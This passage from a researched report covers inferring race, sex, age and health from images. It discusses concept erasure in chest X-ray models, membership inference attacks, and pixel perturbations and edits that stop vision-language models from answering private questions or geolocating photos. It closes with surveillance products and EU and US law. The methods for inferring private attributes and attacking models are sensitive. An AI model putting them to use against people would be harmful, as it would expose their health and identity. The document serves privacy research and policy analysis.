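| BiomedCLIP | Race | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| BiomedCLIP | Age | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| RAD-DINO | Sex | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RAD-DINO | Race | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| RAD-DINO | Age | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

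A small network could still tell men from women almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's features after LEACE, so the method doesn't protect against somebody who trains a new non-linear classifier on the edited features. Even a linear probe scored 0.68, possibly because Askari and Golnari calculated the edit from single X-rays but tested the probes on each patient's average features. The edit lowered diagnostic AUC by only about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

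Some newer methods also aim to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering the attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information is lost. They found that erasure removes less useful information from more capable models, whose features separate different kinds of information more cleanly. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier non-linear methods offer only limited guarantees that the attribute is gone.

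### Does erasure make diagnosis fairer?

Incomplete erasure might still help patients if the diagnostic model mainly uses the linear part of the information. Askari and Golnari tested this by training small neural networks to detect disease from the original and the edited features. They compared each group's underdiagnosis rate with that of the largest group, which was patients aged 60 to 80 in the age comparison and White patients in the race comparison. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model labeled a larger share of that group's sick patients healthy.

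| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The age gaps narrowed, especially for BiomedCLIP, from which LEACE had removed age more completely. This is better evidence that models use age than a probe can provide, because the errors changed when the researchers removed the information. The results for race are unclear. The change for BiomedCLIP could be due to chance, and the gap for RAD-DINO hardly moved. All these figures come from one hospital's data and only three repetitions of the experiment.

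A gap can also narrow because the model misses more illness in the group that was doing better. BiomedCLIP went from missing illness less often in people over 80 than in people aged 60 to 80 (a gap of −2.7 points) to missing it more often (+3.5 points).

He and colleagues' mathematics suggests why this could happen. After LEACE, any linear disease score must have the same average in both groups, even if one group really is sicker. Suppose that 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are sick, and that sick people score two standard deviations above healthy ones. If the whole adjustment is a shift in scores, the older patients' scores have to end up lower by

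(0.40 − 0.20) × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations

than those of younger patients with the same diagnosis. A model that used to miss 16% of sick people in both groups would now miss about 21% of the older ones and 12% of the younger ones. Erasure can therefore create a gap when the groups have different disease rates.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. If the attribute and the disease are associated, edited features that hide the attribute from linear classifiers, both among all patients and among those with the same diagnosis, must also lose all linear information about the disease.

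The main medical example is the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, although a standard check across all patients suggested that the features revealed no more about tubes than the diagnosis did. The edit also made collapsed lungs harder to detect.

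Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal separately among sick and healthy patients. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost to LEACE, and kept the remaining information about tubes within a margin they had set in advance. The tube can still be predicted to the extent that the diagnosis predicts it, but that may be acceptable if the hospital intends to share the diagnosis anyway. This also seems a more sensible aim for fairness, since a model shouldn't have to treat old and young people as equally ill. However, He and colleagues didn't test it on age or race in X-rays, and it has the same weakness against non-linear classifiers.

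### Can a model reveal whose X-rays it learned from?

Another possible reason to remove demographic information is to protect patients' privacy. One risk is membership inference, an attack that tests whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, confirming that someone was in the training set would reveal that they have HIV.

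The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they learned from. Askari and Golnari trained 200 small classifiers on a frozen model's features, each on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. They scored how confidently each classifier gave the correct labels for a patient's X-ray, then compared the 100 classifiers that had learned from that patient (in) with the 100 that had not (out):

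membership AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ is the average score and σ its standard deviation. The method assumes an attacker who has the patient's X-ray and its correct labels and can train many similar classifiers.

The next table shows results for classifiers trained on RAD-DINO's features from Stanford X-rays. Size is the number of units in the classifier's middle layer, and a pass is one run through the training data.

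| Classifier | Diagnosis AUC | Membership AUC | Patients with a membership AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 units, 30 passes | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0% |
| 64 units, 30 passes | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| 512 units, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 units, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Training the largest classifier for longer exposed far more patients without improving its diagnoses. The linear classifier leaked much less and diagnosed at least as well. On the National Institutes of Health X-rays, the long-trained classifier also leaked more, but the simpler options sometimes lost about 0.02 in diagnostic AUC.

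Even when a membership attack has an AUC of 0.907, it can wrongly flag people who were not in the training set. At a threshold that wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, the attack on the largest classifier found 12.4% of members. If 1,000 out of 100,000 people were in the training set, it would flag 124 of them along with 99 non-members. The attack on the linear classifier found 2.9% of members, so it would flag only 29 of them along with 99 non-members.

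Erasing sex, race and age made almost no difference to leakage. The membership AUC went from 0.694 to 0.695 for the linear classifier and from 0.907 to 0.913 for the largest one. Patients were also no more exposed when the model encoded their sex, race or age more clearly. None of the 72 correlations on the Stanford data was stronger than 0.035. The most exposed patients tended to have many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike anyone else's.

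So a hospital that erases demographic information shouldn't assume it has also protected its patients' privacy. But the experiment can't show what complete removal would do, because a small network could still recover sex after the erasure. It also tested only small classifiers added to frozen models, and results may differ when a hospital fine-tunes the whole model.

### Editing photographs before sharing them

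People can also alter a photograph before they post it. *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues, 2018) describes software that changes a face slightly so that a gender classifier gets the gender wrong but a face-matching program still recognises the person. A later paper from the same group combined several such networks, because changes designed to fool one classifier may not fool another. Anyone who can collect altered faces with the correct labels could train a new classifier on them, which might undo the protection.

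*Who Can See Through You* applies a similar idea to vision-language models. Its software adjusts an image's pixels in tiny steps to make a model more likely to reply "don't know" to private questions, while penalising refusals to answer ordinary ones. The table shows how often three models answered.

| Model | Private questions, before | Private questions, after | Ordinary questions, before | Ordinary questions, after |
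|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 77% | 24% | 95% | 91% |
| InstructBLIP | 94% | 14% | 97% | 95% |
| Otter | 93% | 25% | 93% | 89% |

The photographs lose little of their usefulness and stay closer to the originals than with the older method of masking or replacing sensitive areas. But they still contain all the private information. The software also needs access to a particular model's internal workings to calculate the changes, and users don't have that access for systems such as Gemini. Changes calculated for one model may have no effect on another.

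Location guessing provides some evidence of this. *VEILLENS* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) compared several kinds of protection on 500 street photographs taken from cars in 18 European cities. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro located a photograph to within half a kilometre (about a city block) and to within 100 kilometres.

| Protection | Within 0.5 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 87.2% |
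| Blurred text | 37.6% | 82.4% |
| Pixel changes aimed at older scene classifiers | 30.4% | 75.4% |
| Random noise | 28.0% | 74.6% |
| GeoShield, pixel changes aimed at newer image models | 25.2% | 66.8% |
| One edit by GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 50.4% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 52.8% |

The pixel changes calculated to fool older classifiers gave less protection than random noise did. Jin and colleagues also cite *LightShed*, a 2025 study whose method defeated similar pixel patterns meant to protect artists' copyright.

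The researchers' own system, VeilLens, removes the clues instead of trying to confuse the model. GPT-5 lists the details that reveal the location, such as a distinctive stone gate, and other software finds them in the image. The user chooses which details to hide and how precise a location to reveal, and an image generator paints over the chosen areas. GPT-5 then checks the result, and the process can repeat if it still finds clues. In a test on 100 of the photographs, the share located to within a kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three.

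The protection carried over to models other than the one that chose the edits, though not equally well.

| Model guessing the location | Within 0.5 km, original | Within 0.5 km, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 1.2% |

The relative drop is largest for GPT-5.2, perhaps because it relies on the same clues as its predecessor, GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash located the edited photographs about as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash located the originals, so one generation of progress cancelled the protection. Editing that protects a photograph when it is posted may therefore fail against models released a year later.

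The main tests don't include an attacker who trains a model on edited photographs. Such an attacker couldn't recover a street sign that the software has painted over, which gives this method an advantage over pixel patterns. But the attacker could learn to use the remaining clues better.

VeilLens changed about 20% of the pixels on average, while GPT-Image-2 changed nearly all of them. In a user study, 25 participants preferred the edited picture in 106 of 150 choices, and 13 said they would be willing to use the system. However, the edits can replace real buildings with invented ones, which is a problem if the picture was taken to show the building. By default, VeilLens also sends the original photograph to GPT-5, so users must trust that model's provider with the picture whose location they want to hide. Jin and colleagues suggest using a self-hosted model instead.

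## Who could misuse these inferences, and what does the law forbid?

Companies have already sold software that claims to read ethnicity or character from faces. Misuse of inferences from medical scans is still mostly hypothetical.

### Cameras that look for Uyghurs

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang, in western China, where the authorities have detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. In *One Month, 500,000 Face Scans* (2019), a New York Times investigation, Paul Mozur reported that police elsewhere in China were using facial recognition to look for Uyghurs. In the central city of Sanmenxia, a police system checked whether people were Uyghur 500,000 times in one month. Nearly two dozen police departments had sought similar software since 2018.

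Some software for identifying Uyghurs came from large companies. In November 2019, IPVM, a surveillance industry publication, reported that Hikvision was advertising a camera that could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese with at least 90% accuracy. In December 2020, IPVM and The Washington Post described a Huawei document about a 2018 test of software from Megvii that included a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world.

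These reports are good evidence that companies offered the feature and that police wanted it, but not that it works well. The 90% figure is Hikvision's own. If the camera is right 90% of the time, both for Uyghurs and for everyone else, and 100 of the 100,000 people who walk past it are Uyghur, it will correctly flag 90 Uyghurs and wrongly flag 9,990 other people. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags will be Uyghur.

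A false alarm could get somebody stopped or questioned. But correct alarms do more harm here, because the purpose is to single out a persecuted group, and more accurate software would make that easier. The software needs only ordinary camera footage of a face.

### Products that claim to read character

In 2016, Matt McFarland reported in The Washington Post on Faception, an Israeli start-up that claimed to recognise terrorists, paedophiles and professional poker players from their faces. The company said it had a contract with a homeland security agency and could judge some traits with 80% accuracy. Even if it could identify terrorists with 80% accuracy, screening a million travellers, ten of them terrorists, would correctly flag eight people and wrongly flag about 200,000.

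Hiring software has affected far more people. Drew Harwell's *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019), also in The Washington Post, described HireVue, whose system scored video interviews. More than 100 employers had used it on over a million applicants, and facial movements could make up 29% of a person's score. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces.

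That year, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a similar product from a Munich company, Retorio. The personality scores changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared in the background, so such details could lose an applicant the job. Even the better academic attempts to predict personality from faces found only a weak correlation, so an employer who relies on such scores would mostly sort people by chance and by appearance.

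### What insurers, employers and data brokers might do

The feared cases differ in how easily the company could get the image and in how much it would learn.

| Who, and what they want to know | Image needed | How good the inference is | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurer: diabetes | Chest X-ray from a medical file | AUC of 0.77 to 0.84 | Higher price or refusal |
| Health insurer: smoking | Retinal photograph from an eye clinic | AUC of 0.64 to 0.86 | Higher price |
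| Employer: poor health | Photograph of the face | Weak link with survival, shown in cancer patients | Rejection without a stated reason |
| Data broker: illness, income | Photographs posted online | Untested for illness, close to guessing for income | A false record that other companies buy |

An insurer can often ask for health information directly. A life insurer that wants to know about diabetes can request a blood test, which is cheaper and far more accurate than a neural network that reads X-rays. Inferring health from images is more tempting when the law prevents a company from asking, or when the person isn't a customer and doesn't know that anyone is interested.

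In 2017 the life insurer Legal & General America launched SelfieQuote, which estimated a customer's age, sex and body mass index from a selfie to produce a price quote. Customers took the selfie for that purpose, so this is very different from an insurer searching their social media accounts.

It would be a mistake to assume that poor accuracy protects people. Take the chest X-ray network that detected 85% of known diabetes cases and wrongly flagged 32% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 of them diabetic, it would flag 85 people with diabetes and 288 without. About 23% of the flagged group would have the disease, compared with 2.4% of the rest. If each diabetic customer costs $5,000 a year more to insure, the insurer can cover that cost by charging everyone it flags an extra

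$5,000 × 85 / (85 + 288) ≈ $1,140

The insurer breaks even on the flagged group, so it has no financial reason to correct the errors. But 288 people would pay $1,140 a year because of a disease they don't have, and they might never find out why.

In the United States, the Affordable Care Act bars health insurers from charging individual customers more for being ill, but in most states insurers can charge smokers up to 50% more. That gives them a reason to identify smokers, which the retinal network does badly.

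An employer could attempt these inferences with only a profile photograph, but would learn very little. Data brokers are perhaps the hardest to control, because a broker could run a general AI model over millions of photographs for a few cents each, and a person wrongly listed as ill would have no obvious way to find out. If the broker had already sold the list, correcting its own record wouldn't correct the buyers' copies.

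### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on attribute inference. Its term is biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of their bodily data. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that do this to individuals in order to infer any of these:

- race
- religion or philosophy of life
- political views
- whether they belong to a trade union
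- sexual orientation or sex life

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and its penalties on 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (DLA Piper, 2025).

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the ban, although this interpretation doesn't bind the courts. One of its examples of a prohibited system analyses the faces in people's social media photographs to guess their politics and send them targeted messages. Another "claims to be capable of" deducing religion from tattoos or faces, so on the Commission's interpretation a company can't escape the ban by admitting that its product doesn't work.

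There are several exemptions and gaps:

- **Sorting datasets.** Developers may label or filter images that they acquired lawfully, for instance to check that their training data represents every ethnic group.
- **Police work.** The ban doesn't cover "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The Commission discusses this mainly as sorting collections of images, but the wording is loose. A police force that used it to justify a European version of the Uyghur alarm would still face a separate EU rule against discriminatory profiling.
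- **Minor features of another service.** A shop may analyse a customer's face so that they can try on glasses virtually.
- **Groups.** Software may categorise a crowd as a whole if it doesn't categorise the individuals in it.
- **Skin and eye colour.** The Commission distinguishes sorting people by colour, which is not banned, from inferring their race.
- **Clothes and accessories.** Inferring religion from a cross or a headscarf isn't biometric categorisation, because neither is part of the body.

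The last gap matters for vision-language models because they rely heavily on objects. A model that infers someone's politics from a poster on the wall falls outside this ban, even if it is more accurate than one that uses the face. The old argument about whether networks detect sexual orientation from people's jaws or their glasses could also become a legal one. A company that claimed its software relied on glasses would probably lose if the software analysed the whole face, since it would still be using biometric data.

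### What is left out, and what counts as high-risk

Sex, age and health are not on the banned list, but the Act treats systems that make some of these inferences as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) specify which attributes lead to those duties. Data protection law already lists certain kinds of personal data as sensitive, and the draft applies the high-risk label to sensitive attributes that the ban does not cover.

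| Attribute inferred from a person's body | Rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, sex life, orientation | Banned since February 2025 |
| Health, ethnic origin, genetic data | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Sex, age | Not high-risk in itself |

How a system is used can still make it high-risk. Software that estimates travellers' age and sex at a border is not high-risk, for instance, but could become so if officials use the results to judge who poses a threat. Employment decisions and insurance pricing are also on the high-risk list, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Since August 2026, organisations that use permitted biometric categorisation systems have generally had to tell the people concerned, even when the system infers only sex or age.

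Personality is not on the list of sensitive traits either, so the rules for character-reading products depend on their use. A hiring product would be high-risk. One that infers applicants' emotions from their faces may fall under a separate ban on emotion recognition at work. Another ban would apply if somebody used software like Faception's to predict crime from personality traits alone.

Neither the draft nor the earlier guidelines explain how to tell race from ethnic origin. The draft treats an airport camera that sorts passengers by ethnic origin as high-risk, which implies that it could be legal. But the earlier guidelines use estimating "ethnicity" from a face as an example of individual categorisation, which the ban covers if its other conditions hold. A company selling a Uyghur detector in Europe could argue that Uyghurs are an ethnic group and not a race, and courts will probably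 have to decide whether that matters.

The Act also defines biometric data more broadly than data protection law does, because the data doesn't need to identify anybody. The Commission's draft guidelines give hand veins, heartbeats and how a person walks as examples. The Commission classifies a system that detects early disease from a patient's walk as high-risk. A network that infers illness from a retinal photograph would presumably count too, although the draft doesn't discuss medical scans in this context. The draft is not binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use the final version as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

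The high-risk duties were supposed to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric categorisation and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay may last longer for some systems, because a developer that has already put a model of a system on the market by the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

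### Is a guess about someone sensitive data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to attribute inference. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The sensitive categories include health, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation.

A selfie doesn't explicitly disclose that someone has diabetes, so it matters whether the law treats an inferred attribute as sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required some officials to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Although a name is not sensitive in itself, the Court held that publishing it was a use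 of sensitive data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

Two later judgments make the rule more relevant to machine predictions. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court said that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about online pharmacy orders (C-21/23), it held that an order can be health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. A network's output is also a probability, so a company can't easily defend itself by saying that its network is often wrong.

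Taken literally, this reasoning could make almost every photograph sensitive, since software can deduce something from nearly all of them. Under the GDPR's explanatory text, photographs shouldn't automatically count as sensitive biometric data. A sensible reading is that keeping a holiday picture is ordinary processing, but using software to estimate illness from it is not. The Court hasn't yet decided a case about a network that infers health from a face.

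Sex and age aren't sensitive categories under the GDPR, but a company still needs a lawful reason to infer them. Anonymous images fall outside the GDPR. Whether an unnamed X-ray is anonymous depends partly on who holds it. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025 (C-413/23 P) that data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the person. Neural networks can match two X-rays of the same patient, so a recipient that also holds named X-rays has a weaker case for calling the unnamed ones anonymous.

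These rules may change. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### What American law covers

The United States has no general federal law on attribute inference. The rules that apply depend on who holds the image, where the person lives and what the holder does with the inference.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written permission before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint, retina or iris scan, or scan of hand or face geometry, and bars them from selling such data. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over its photo-tagging feature.

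The law controls the collection of the scan but not what the company infers from it, so a company with the necessary signed permission could estimate a person's age, race or health without breaking this law. The definition also excludes ordinary photographs, information captured from patients in healthcare settings, and X-rays, MRI scans and other images used for diagnosis. It includes retina scans, but a fundus photograph taken at an eye clinic would usually be exempt.

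Several courts have accepted that the law can cover software that measures the face in an ordinary photograph. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that a face scan is covered only if it could identify the person. A network that estimates illness and keeps no data that could identify anyone might therefore be exempt.

**Health privacy.** The main federal health-privacy rules, issued under a law called HIPAA, apply to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. The rules no longer apply to data that a hospital has de-identified, either by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small or by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and full-face photographs.

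HIPAA's list of identifiers to remove includes full-face photographs but not chest X-rays, sex or race. So a hospital can remove the listed identifiers and share a chest X-ray, and HIPAA doesn't limit what the recipient infers from it. Removing the identifiers isn't enough if the hospital actually knows that the recipient could identify the patient. But the health department's guidance says that knowing about published re-identification methods doesn't count, so hospitals can still share X-rays this way despite the research on matching them.

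Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule added § 92.210, which covers tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find such tools that use those characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use.

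Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The government's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and § 92.210 is not among them. But the government may not enforce it vigorously. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about rules or practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is how a biased diagnostic model would usually do harm.

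### A hospital model that encodes race

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find disease on chest X-rays. A probe can recover a patient's race from the model's features, even though nobody trained the model to predict race.

In Europe, the ban on biometric categorisation doesn't apply to this model, because the Commission reads the ban as covering only systems whose objective is to infer a listed attribute, and this model's objective is to find disease. Under the GDPR, one could argue from the Lithuanian case that the X-ray reveals racial origin. That would make little practical difference, because an X-ray taken for diagnosis is already sensitive health data, which the hospital can use under the exception for medical care.

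Once the high-risk duties begin in August 2028, the developer will have to look for biases that could harm patients. To compare error rates between racial groups, it needs to know the patients' race. The new Article 4a lets the developer use this data only if other data wouldn't be enough, few people have access, nobody passes the data on, and the developer deletes it once the bias is fixed. Hospitals may do the same, but Article 4a doesn't oblige them to.

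Many European hospitals don't record race. Filling in the missing data with a network that predicts race from X-rays would be unwise, though the exemption for labelling datasets might allow it. Race networks trained on American patients gave implausible results abroad, and an audit based on wrong labels could miss a real disparity between racial groups.

In the United States, neither the Illinois law nor HIPAA prevents a hospital from using the model for care. The general ban on discrimination in § 92.210 applies, but the duty to search for risky tools covers those with "input variables or factors that measure race" and the other protected characteristics. A chest X-ray isn't obviously such a variable, and the rule's text doesn't settle whether it counts. A hospital could argue that it had no duty to examine the model, while a patient could reply that a feature measures race if a probe can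 recover race from it.

Neither legal system makes it illegal for a model to encode race, which seems right, since a model can encode race without using it. The hospital's legal risk depends on whether the model treats some patients worse, and the hospital can't know that without comparing error rates across patient groups.

### A company that estimates illness from profile photographs

Now suppose that a company downloads profile photographs, estimates who has diabetes or heart disease, and sells the results to insurers and employers.

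The EU's ban on inferring race and similar attributes doesn't list health, so it doesn't cover this software. The ban on mass scraping of faces doesn't cover it either, because that ban applies only to databases that can be used for facial recognition. If an employer used the software to detect depression or burnout, the Commission would treat that as banned emotion recognition, but using it to detect diabetes would not break that ban.

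Under the draft guidelines, the system would be high-risk from December 2027. Some listed systems can avoid that label if they perform only a minor or preparatory task, but this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, for example by estimating their health.

The GDPR is the more immediate obstacle. The company is inferring health, so it needs an exception to Article 9, and the only realistic one is explicit consent. It has only a weak argument that people made the information public by posting the picture, because someone who publishes their face has not clearly chosen to publish a diagnosis. Nor can it avoid the rule by pointing to its errors, because a false entry saying that someone has diabetes gets the same protection as a true one. Without consent, the business is almost certainly illegal in the EU today, and the fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover,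 whichever is higher.

In the United States, the restrictions depend on the state. HIPAA doesn't apply, because the company doesn't treat or insure anyone and took the photographs from the internet. In Illinois, the company would need a person's written permission if its software makes a scan of their face that could identify them. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 fits the case much better, because it covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. It generally requires consent to collect this information and a separate signed authorisation to sell it.

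Buyers of these inferences have legal duties too. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars most employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, but it is less clear whether buying a guess about an applicant's disability counts as asking. To challenge this, the applicant would also have to find out that the employer had bought one.
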